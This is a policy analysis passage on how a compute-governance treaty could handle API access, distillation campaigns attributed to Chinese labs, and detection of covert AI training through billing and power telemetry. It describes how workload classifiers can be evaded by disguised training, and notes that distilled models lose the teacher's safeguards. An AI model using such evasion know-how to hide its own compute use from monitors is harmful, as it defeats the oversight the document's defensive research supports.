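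Gudibande and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results from an earlier experiment in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models improved little on tasks that the answers didn't cover, and they learned ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. This is compatible with DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek started from a stronger base model and trained it on answers that included long reasoning. Distillation seems to work best when a model has already learned most of the knowledge it needs in pretraining.

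Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, mentions internal research in which distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and tool use. The research also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the saved answers it was trained on contain little about those subjects. The teacher model's safeguards do not carry over to the student. Anthropic gives no figures, so outsiders can't judge the size of the effects.

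### What distillation costs

Suppose a developer wants 10 billion tokens of answers, and both teacher and student have 100 billion active parameters. On the 1,000-chip cluster from the earlier comparison, with the same utilization as before, the two main steps take:

- generating the answers: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹⁰ = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 5.6 hours;
- training the student: 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4.2 hours, the same as for the full fine-tuning job in the earlier example.

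The whole job takes less than ten hours, compared with 90 days for pretraining a model of the same size on the same cluster. The developer doesn't need the cluster, because the host's chips generate the answers and the developer can do the training on a few servers of its own. The answers would come to about 40 gigabytes of text.

Buying the answers is expensive by comparison. In July, Fortune (2026) put the price of Anthropic's Fable at $50 per million output tokens, so 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000. If Fable had 450 billion active parameters, which is Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series, generating those tokens would take about 25,000 chip-hours, or about $76,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The parameter count and the chip-hour price are both guesses, but they suggest that the customer is mostly paying for the model rather than the chips.

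### The campaigns that labs reported in 2026

Distillation is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The complaints are about developers who use another company's model without permission, usually through false accounts.

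Anthropic published its first set of accusations in February and a longer one in September. It attributes the later campaigns with "high confidence" to particular companies.

| Company named | Period | Accounts reported | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Nearly 5,000 in one group, plus a second group | Over 151 million |
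| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Not given | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

The Alibaba figure was much lower in June, when Anthropic accused operators linked to the company of taking 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

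Some of these companies also used Claude to help develop models. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had it help build reinforcement-learning environments and research model designs, Zhipu used it to grade outputs and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. An account can therefore supply both research labour and training data.

OpenAI made its accusation on 30 September. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 when it stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence,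 and it was unsure whether all the activity was connected.

The US government has backed the labs. In a September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

The replies have come mainly from Chinese officials rather than the companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the June accusation for the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*,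 report that China's commerce ministry answered the advisory in September by calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) also relayed the ministry's position that the US charges have no basis in fact or law. The ministry had already made both arguments about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

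Distillation is common, as the ministry says, but that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and stolen payment details. Fortune (2026) reported that the line between fraud and normal industry practice was already in dispute in February.

### How much distillation explains

The three US agencies describe distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes more cautiously that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Others doubt that distillation matters so much. The researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some also cited K3's own technical innovations. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks Moonshot clearly did distil Claude but that this is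 "nothing close to the whole story", because K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explains many of its gains.

Even with distillation, Moonshot needed many chips. The Information reported that the company trained K3 on Nvidia hardware, including the advanced Blackwell generation, and would need more for the larger K4.

The volumes also suggest a limited role. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion tokens, or 6 percent of the 5 trillion in the 90-day pretraining run. That is a lot of material for the later stages of training but far too little to replace pretraining.

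The advisory is weaker evidence than its official status suggests. The agencies write that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had drawn on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September, so at least part of that account must be wrong. The labs also have a stake in their accusations, because they compete with the companies they accuse. In July, OpenAI's president would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. It is fair to conclude that large campaigns took place and helped with post-training, but nobody has published a comparison that shows how much they helped.

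### What an API host can see

An API host usually knows the name, email address and payment method on each account, the network its requests come from, which model it uses and how many tokens it buys. The host also handles the prompts and answers. Anthropic looks for accounts that share payment or network details, runs programs that detect extraction attempts, and can require proof of identity. The three US agencies advise hosts to watch for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

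The host's information has large gaps. Under some customers' contracts, the host keeps no prompts. Other customers buy through resellers, and Anthropic found one account that was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. The host also can't see what customers do with the answers.

Distillation is hard to recognise from a single account. The 4,000 users in OpenAI's case sent an average of four prompts each over two days. Xiaomi's requests averaged about 13 per account per day, fewer than many programmers send in a morning. If a developer spread a $500,000 order for 10 billion Fable tokens over 5,000 accounts, the bill for each account would be $100.

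The prompts can be ordinary too, because some of them come from ordinary users. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, passed the answers off as Kimi's and kept at least some of these exchanges for training. An inspector who read one of those requests would have seen a real person's request for help. Alibaba was easier to catch because it attached the same instruction to every request.

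A company may distill a model without sending it any requests itself. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of the reseller's users. The host's records would show who sent the requests behind SenseTime's transcripts, but not that SenseTime had trained on them.

Treaty parties could not solve this by exchanging prompts. The requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included working passwords for a Russian government database, and Moonshot's included surveillance data on a person whom cameras had followed around Chengdu. Few governments would agree to a notice that might pass such material to a rival. *Beyond Training* points out that even within one country, monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does.

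### The June 2026 order

The US government briefly treated model access itself as an export. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could receive Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to public reports, officials had heard that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that could give users unrestricted help finding and exploiting software flaws.

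Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June, the department dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. S&P Global (2026) dates a partial reversal to about two and a half weeks after the letter, or roughly the end of June. By September, Anthropic described Fable as its top generally accessible model.

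The shutdown also matters to the argument over Kimi K3, which the agencies say Moonshot trained on a significant amount of Fable 5 data. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only shortly before the letter, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Fable 5 can have been on general sale for only a few weeks before K3 came out. Moonshot could have collected many answers for late training in that time, but Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability.

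No weights left Anthropic's control when a foreign customer used either model, and it was unclear whether the letter covered such use. IAPS quotes the letter as applying to the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States in any manner". That could mean only copying the weights abroad, or it could include sending the model's answers abroad over the internet. The letter relied on controls meant for military-intelligence users and set no technical definition, so it didn't specify which part of the model it restricted.

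Mayer Brown read the letter as treating API access as a controlled "release". The firm called this novel because it departed from older advisory opinions on remote use by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Congress was also still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be partly unnecessary if the government could already control API access this way. Treating the model itself as "technology" was also difficult, because the law defines that term as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter didn't identify one.

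Anthropic evidently assumed that remote use was covered, since it switched off the service. That is weak evidence of what the law meant, because a company facing export penalties has good reason to choose the broadest reading. A customer with employees in Canada sued to set the order aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's powers. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked what the legal basis was and whether freely available models had the same abilities. S&P Global reported that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that such letters do not need the interagency review that licences do.

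A treaty that used only the phrase "transferring a model" would invite the same dispute. Its drafters would have to specify whether the phrase means delivering a copy of the weights or letting someone use the model over a network.

The episode also shows that a rule on model access has little in common with a rule on compute. The June letter could have applied to a single question from one Canadian employee, which would take a few seconds to process on one chip, but it would not have applied to a foreign company renting 100,000 chips to run its own model.

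### Using a model without controlling the chips

The argument for leaving API access out of a compute treaty is that the customer gets to use a model, not chips. Someone who rents chips can switch them from translation to training overnight, but an API customer can only send requests to the model on offer, and the host can refuse or record those requests or end the service. The host also processes many customers' requests together, so no particular chips are reserved for one customer. If the host finds a way to run the model with half the computation, the customer still gets the same answers, which suggests that the customer was not buying computation.

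The argument is convincing for a closed model such as Fable, where most of the price seems to pay for the model, but much less convincing for open-weight models. Fortune gives a price of $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4, so 10 billion would cost $8,700. Because the weights are free, a customer who pays a foreign host to run such a model is paying for chips, electricity and maintenance, and is in effect renting compute, but billed by the token. A customer is also renting compute if a host reserves a fixed number of chips for that customer's requests, whichever model the chips run.

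Distillation raises a different objection, because the customer can use answers that took a great deal of compute to make possible to train lasting weights. But counting this as a transfer of compute would define compute very loosely. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model would also have received all the compute that went into training it, and no notice from a chip provider could keep track of that.

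### Three choices for a drafter

Exempting API access completely would be the simplest choice. Hosts would not have to report on their millions of customers, and governments would not have to discuss which models are dangerous. But the exemption would also encourage chip owners to relabel rentals as API access. For example, a chip owner could load an open-weight model onto 10,000 chips and give one foreign customer exclusive use of it through an API without reporting it.

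Requiring notice for very large accounts would deal with that case but would be a poor way to find distillers. If the threshold were 10²³ FLOP a year and the model had 450 billion active parameters, an account would cross it after about 110 billion tokens, which would cost about $5.6 million at Fable's output price. Roughly ten people using AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend that much in a year, so the rule would cover many ordinary software companies. A distiller buying 10 billion tokens would use less than a tenth of the threshold, even if it bought them all through one account.

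Alibaba's reported campaign would have exceeded the compute threshold in total. At 2,000 tokens per exchange and the same model size, 151 million exchanges take about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. But if Alibaba had divided them evenly among 5,000 accounts, each would have used less than a thousandth of the threshold, and the host would have had to link the accounts before it knew that a notice was due. A test based on capacity would miss even the campaign as a whole, which needed only the equivalent of about 350 H100s running for three months. Long prompts could raise that number several times, but it would still be below the 5,000-chip threshold used in the previous section.

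A separate duty on model access would fall on the company that controls the model, which may not own any chips. It could apply from the first request, with no compute threshold, and cover models that states had agreed to list because of their capabilities. The list of approved organisations in the 26 June letter shows how this might work for a model like Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't offer that model to the general public, so it knows who its customers are, and it reports no attempts to distil the model. A similar list would be unworkable for Fable 5, because anyone with a credit card can buy access. For such models, a developer could usefully report only that it has opened the service to customers in a given country, and perhaps any large distillation campaign it has uncovered.

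States would have to agree on the list, which would be difficult. They would be arguing over one another's best products, and they would have to keep changing the list as free models caught up. An agreement on compute might never be finished if it had to wait for states to settle the list.

The compute clause should probably exclude ordinary access to closed models, and count reserved capacity and paid use of open-weight models under the same threshold as rented chips. States that also want to know who can use the most dangerous closed models could negotiate a separate duty for models with restricted access. Neither measure would stop distillation. The labs are more likely to detect it by comparing records of suspicious accounts, as the three US agencies recommend, because a campaign that looks small to each lab may look very large in their combined records.

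## Checking what a provider can tell about a workload

A provider can use its billing records to count rented chips, reserved capacity and tokens sold. If a treaty treats training differently from inference, the provider also needs to know which one the chips are running. On most rentals it has to work this out from indirect signs such as power draw and network traffic, a process engineers call workload classification.

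### What the bill shows

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed starting with billing records, since the chips and hours on a bill set an upper limit on the customer's computation. At peak speed, 1,000 H100s could do this much in 90 days:

9.89 × 10¹⁷ × 7,776,000 ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

To allow for training with 8-bit numbers, a cautious provider would double this to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still less than GPT-4's training took, so the provider can tell from the bill alone that the customer didn't train a model on GPT-4's scale with these chips.

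The provider can learn a little more from the network. A customer whose servers lack the fast links that pretraining needs is probably not pretraining. The provider's network map shows which machines can reach one another and could therefore have worked on the same job. Many providers also meter the data that enters and leaves the data centre, which could reveal that chips elsewhere were working on the job too.

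Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that trains one model over three months, using a different provider each month, does only a third of the computation with each provider, but still at the rate of a large training run.

Billing records don't show what a customer did with its chips, because 90 days of pretraining costs the same as 90 days of running a chatbot. In 2024, a provider could reasonably guess that a customer ordering tens of thousands of closely linked chips meant to train a model. That guess is less reliable now because companies also use clusters of that size to serve models.

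Heim and colleagues thought that providers could probably recognise large-scale pretraining and inference from the technical records they keep to maintain their machines. Their main evidence was academic work in which a program had identified AI workloads with 95 percent accuracy. But they cautioned that those researchers had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that real customers are more varied. They added that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

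### How training looks from outside

A chip's power draw changes during a training step. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, measured it ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power. The backward pass, which takes twice the arithmetic, lasted longer, and its power draw varied more. Power dropped whenever the software paused to save a copy of the weights.

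The optimizer update follows the backward pass and applies the corrections to the weights. It takes little arithmetic, but the chip has to read and rewrite every weight it is training, along with the running averages stored for each one. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so power dips briefly, which does not happen during inference.

In a large training run, thousands of chips switch at the same time between computing and exchanging corrections to the model. Their combined power draw therefore rises and falls in a regular rhythm, which a meter on the building's power supply can detect.

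Inference has its own pattern of power use. The chip processes a prompt all at once, which takes a lot of power, and then produces the answer token by token, which takes less because the chip is mostly waiting for memory. When many people use a model, their requests start and stop at different times and the pattern blurs. But Wang and colleagues found that serving also has a regular rhythm if a fixed number of requests start together and finish at about the same time.

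The level of a chip's power draw is a poor guide to its workload by itself. Once a chip reaches its power limit, extra work makes the job take longer but doesn't increase the power draw. A provider therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

### Three tests from 2026

For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving into and out of the chip. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency.

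They then trained a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees. From 30 seconds of readings, it determined with 98.2 percent accuracy whether a chip was training. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of everything else. The test runs were new, but the classifier's training data often included other runs of the same job. When the researchers left one undisguised job at a time out of that data, average accuracy was 97.6 percent.

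In the same study, 101 of 286 inference set-ups on an H100 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the same range as training, so a snapshot of that ratio isn't enough to distinguish the two.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. They recorded every model during inference and three forms of fine-tuning.

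The researchers' classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, on models it hadn't seen. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. When the researchers kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell to about 95 percent, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

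Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied the power supply to a whole facility. They simulated a data centre because they had no real one to measure. A single large job took 90 percent of the AI power, and small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background. Their detector searched five minutes of power readings for the large job's rhythm and followed it as it sped up or slowed down. It found at least 96 percent of the undisguised training runs. When the large job was inference, the detector mistook it for training 1 percent of the time.

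Tracking changes in the rhythm proved essential. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98 percent of perfectly steady runs but only 23 percent of those whose rhythm drifted moderately. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

| Study | Measurement | Work compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine built-in chip readings, once a second | Training, inference and other work, on machines with up to eight chips | 98.2 percent accuracy |
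| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables of one chip | Fine-tuning, inference and non-AI work | 97 percent accuracy |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power draw of a whole facility | One large training run or one large inference job | At least 96 percent of training runs found, with 1 percent false alarms |

The percentages aren't comparable across methods, because the tasks differed and the last result comes from a simulation. But together they make it likely that ordinary training leaves signs a provider can measure in several independent ways.

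All three studies also tested detection against operators or customers who try to hide their training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked and used a disguise that the newer version had not been trained on. The detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

Hiding a workload can make it much less efficient, though. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result, and a full day of simulated monitoring still detected at least 87 percent of the runs. A company might prefer to file a notice rather than accept this overhead, but a military programme might accept it.

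### What the tests left out

None of the studies shows that a provider can tell fine-tuning from pretraining. Rahman and Tajdari put ordinary training, fine-tuning and LoRA under one label, and Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no pretraining. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, fine-tuning usually has a slower rhythm than pretraining, but the ranges overlap and the detector responds to both.

This gap matters less if the clause has a compute threshold, because the bill shows the size of the job. The 21-minute LoRA job from the earlier example uses about 3 chip-hours, while a job running on 1,000 chips for 90 days would use more than 2 million. The provider should take the size from the bill, not a power meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much computation a dishonest operator could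 have run.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious omission. Neither of the two studies that used real chips included it among its training runs, and the simulation modelled only conventional training and fine-tuning. The part of reinforcement learning that generates attempts typically runs on ordinary serving software, as *Jet-RL* (2026) describes.

Measurements from a real project suggest that classifiers could struggle with reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the energy used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. During reinforcement learning, the chips that generated attempts drew about 600 watts each. The chips that updated the weights drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three quarters of their time waiting for attempts. To a provider looking at those readings, the first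 group would have seemed to be serving a model and the second would have seemed mostly idle.

Some developers use the same chips in turn for generating text and updating the model. Gholipour et al. (2026) found in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that generation took 49 to 58 percent of the time in one such set-up. A classifier might recognise the updates between rounds of generation, but nobody has published a test of this.

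No study identified the purpose of inference either. A model draws much the same power whether it is answering customers or looking for security flaws. Rahman and Tajdari cite another project that could distinguish families of inference workloads, though not their purposes, with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It read very detailed counters, which made the work take at least 13 times as long.

Ordinary commercial serving, where false alarms would do the most harm, also got too little testing. Rahman and Tajdari list serving many users at once among the workloads they did not cover. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings cover only the processing of prompts, not the token-by-token generation of answers. Kimpson and colleagues built their own model of inference and haven't checked it against measurements from a real service. They also warn that some legitimate serving, such as a large batch of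 queued requests, may have a rhythm like training's. When they simulated requests arriving at regular intervals, their classifiers labelled nearly all of this inference as training.

It is also unclear how well workloads can be recognised at larger scales, because the largest machine in any of the real measurements had eight chips. Bigger runs may be easier to recognise because they involve more communication, but their steps can also take longer. The 1,000-chip pretraining example takes about six seconds per step, compared with roughly 0.7 to 2 seconds in the simulated runs. The H200 recordings lasted only five seconds, which is less than one such six-second step. Longer recordings would probably solve this, but that needs to be tested on a real cluster.

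### Bare machines, confidential computing and privacy

The reported accuracy also depends on the readings being genuine. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader: a cloud customer that controls its own programs but not the operating system, and a data-centre operator that controls everything and could report false numbers. A customer renting a bare machine falls between the two. It doesn't own the hardware but installs the operating system, so it could switch off a monitoring program or feed it invented readings.

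To prevent this, a chip would have to sign its own readings and protect the monitoring software from changes. In the meantime, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signals that remain useful when neither the machine nor the chip can be trusted, such as changes in how long test computations take when other work competes for the chip. These signals could supplement other evidence, but for bare machines it is simpler for a provider to measure from outside. The provider owns the cables and the power supply, and it can fit a meter without touching the customer's software.

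An outside meter works well if the provider is honest. But a provider that could lose its biggest customer has a reason not to look closely, so a treaty would need a way for inspectors to check the provider's equipment. A meter for the whole building also doesn't show which customer is training. Kimpson and colleagues' classifiers still detected a training run that drew only half the metered power, but the provider would need separate readings for each customer's racks to find out whose it was.

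Confidential computing makes inspection harder in one way and easier in another. Some modern chips, including the H100, can run a customer's work in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also vouch for what is running there:

1. The customer loads a program into the protected area.
2. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
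3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The provider compares the signed hash with the hash of a program it already knows.

If the known program can only run finished models, a match shows that the customer isn't using it to train, without the provider ever seeing the model or the requests. A match with a general-purpose program would show very little, because the customer could use it for almost anything.

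Heim and colleagues thought customers might eventually use this technique to prove finer details, such as which data they had trained on or how much compute they had used. They said nobody had yet fully tested such proofs in commercial service. The proofs would cover only the chips the customer chose to include.

A treaty party that suspects the chip's manufacturer of building in a back door would also have little reason to trust the chip's signature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting round this with equipment on the data centre's outside connections that would hash everything entering or leaving. Inspectors would keep only the hashes. Later they could pick some at random and require the operator to produce the matching data inside a secure facility, where software would check it without showing it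 to the inspectors.

Checking 3,200 randomly chosen records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand. The proposal is a design, not a working device, and it doesn't classify workloads by itself. It would make a false declaration riskier, because the evidence would still exist months later.

Power readings also raise privacy problems. Rahman and Tajdari describe their nine readings as preserving privacy because they contain no code, weights or training data, which is fair for readings taken once a second. Much faster measurements can reveal more, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A provider that records current millions of times a second is therefore collecting data its customers would want to protect. It could reduce the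 risk by taking fewer readings and deleting them soon after classification. The notice to a foreign government would need to include only the conclusion.

### When most of the flags are false

A classifier that is right 98 percent of the time can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a provider has 10,000 rentals, of which 100 involve training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to each rental:

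- true flags: 98.9 percent of 100, or about 99;
- false flags: 3.06 percent of 9,900, or about 303.

The provider would flag 402 customers, and only about a quarter of them would be training. In the study, 97 percent of the flags were correct, because more than half of the readings came from training. The classifier is equally good in both cases, but the provider has 99 customers that are not training for every one that is.

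The study's error rates describe 30-second stretches of readings, so applying them to whole rentals is a simplification. A 90-day rental contains 259,200 such stretches. At 3.06 percent, one chip in an honest customer's rental would produce about 7,900 false flags, so the provider would need a rule for combining them, such as flagging a customer only if most of a day's readings look like training. If the errors were random, that rule would clear almost every honest customer. But a customer whose normal work resembles training will probably look suspicious every day. The error rate per rental could therefore be well below or well above 3 percent.

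Customer declarations and follow-up questions can remove most false flags. Heim and colleagues suggested that a provider verify each large customer's identity, ask what it intends to do, and follow up if the answer conflicts with the classifier's result. Banks handle unusual payments similarly.

Suppose that 90 of the 100 customers that train declare it, so the provider can report them without relying on the classifier. The classifier then flags about 10 customers that trained without declaring it, along with the same 303 that did not train. Only 3 percent of these 313 flags are correct, so reporting them immediately would be a mistake. The provider instead asks all 313 customers for an explanation. If 95 percent of the honest customers and 10 percent of the dishonest ones give a convincing explanation, 15 false flags and 9 true ones remain.

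The provider can also start by using billing records to exclude rentals below the treaty's threshold. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 rentals are above the threshold and that 60 of those involve training. The table compares the procedures, using the same assumptions about honesty for each.

| Procedure | Training rentals reported | Other rentals wrongly reported | Share of reports that are right |
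|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone, all 10,000 rentals | 99 of 100 | 303 | 25 percent |
| Declarations, classifier and questions, all 10,000 rentals | 99 of 100 | 15 | 87 percent |
| Classifier alone, 500 largest rentals | 59 of 60 | 13 | 82 percent |
| Declarations, classifier and questions, 500 largest rentals | 59 of 60 | 1 | 99 percent |

Looking only at large rentals helps nearly as much as questioning 313 customers, and it takes almost no effort. A provider that used both methods would need to question only about 19 customers.

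An honest customer must be able to answer the provider's questions with evidence. A customer that says it serves a model could show its job records or let the chip sign a statement about the program it is running. It could also declare how many tokens it produced, and the provider could compare that number with the energy used. This would be a rough check at best. Wang and colleagues found that the energy per output token fell by a factor of 17 to 72 as simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 256, so only a very large mismatch would be good evidence that the customer's account was false.

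A provider can also set the classifier to require stronger evidence for a flag, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, while a provider would probably want fewer. A treaty that let providers choose this setting would produce fewer flags than one that specified it.

The calculation is too optimistic about the customers that matter most, because those that train without declaring it are also the most likely to disguise their work. If detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the 10 undeclared customers, the provider would flag 4 to 9 of them, and 4 to 8 would still be flagged after questioning. A notice based only on chips and hours would cover every undeclared customer whose rental was above the threshold, because disguising the work doesn't reduce the chips or hours they are billed for.

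## Choosing the trigger and testing the clause

Capacity is an attractive trigger for a notice because customers can't easily disguise how many chips they pay for. But a notice about capacity doesn't reveal what the customer is doing, and some of the other states would want a treaty mainly to learn that.

### What each trigger asks of a provider

A drafter could require notice when a customer declares that it will train a model, when it has used a set number of operations in training, or when it gains the use of a set amount of capacity for any purpose. A fourth option is to keep the capacity trigger but exempt listed uses.

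| Trigger | What the provider must know | When it must know | How an error would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared workload | What the customer plans to do | Before the job | Only if later evidence, such as power readings, contradicts the declaration |
| Training operations | How much of the customer's computation went into training | During the job or after it | A total above what the bill allows is clearly wrong, but a false split between training and inference leaves no trace on the bill |
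| Capacity | The number and type of chips, and the customer's ultimate parent company | Before the job | The notice doesn't match the bill, the chips in the building or the power supply |
| Capacity with exemptions | The same, and whether the use is on the exempt list | Before the job, and whenever the use changes | As for capacity, except that a false claim to an exemption keeps the whole rental out of the notices |

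A trigger based on capacity allows earlier notice than one based on training operations. A provider knows the capacity when it signs the contract, so other states can receive notice before the customer starts using the chips. It can't know how many operations a customer will use in training until the customer has used them. Any advance estimate would depend on the customer's plans, so it would have the same weakness as a declaration.

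Errors about capacity are also the easiest to find without reading anybody's code, because an inspector can compare the number of chips in a building with the contracts but can't count the training runs there.

### The US rule of November 2026

The most developed capacity rule so far is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect in the United States on 19 November. BIS said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

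The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip speed. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by not asking.

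BIS did this by controlling chips according to how a data centre will use them, without declaring that remote access is itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's older position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. A treaty wouldn't need this indirect approach, because its drafters could name the grant of access as the event that requires notice.

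The rule's summary gives its purpose as stopping companies in the listed countries from training advanced models, but its longer explanation covers computing power for the "training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI). The trigger doesn't depend on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Apart from one exemption, a supplier has to find out who will use the chips and how much computing power they will get, but not whether they will train anything. This differs clearly from the earlier US rules that singled out training.

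The remote-access control is still a national licensing rule, unlike a treaty notice. A supplier has to wait for permission, which BIS can refuse, and the information goes to only one government. A French company could rent 100,000 chips in Japan without triggering the control, whereas a treaty notice would presumably cover any foreign customer, including American ones. A wrong licensing decision can also block a sale, while a wrong notice can be corrected later, so a treaty can use a broader trigger.

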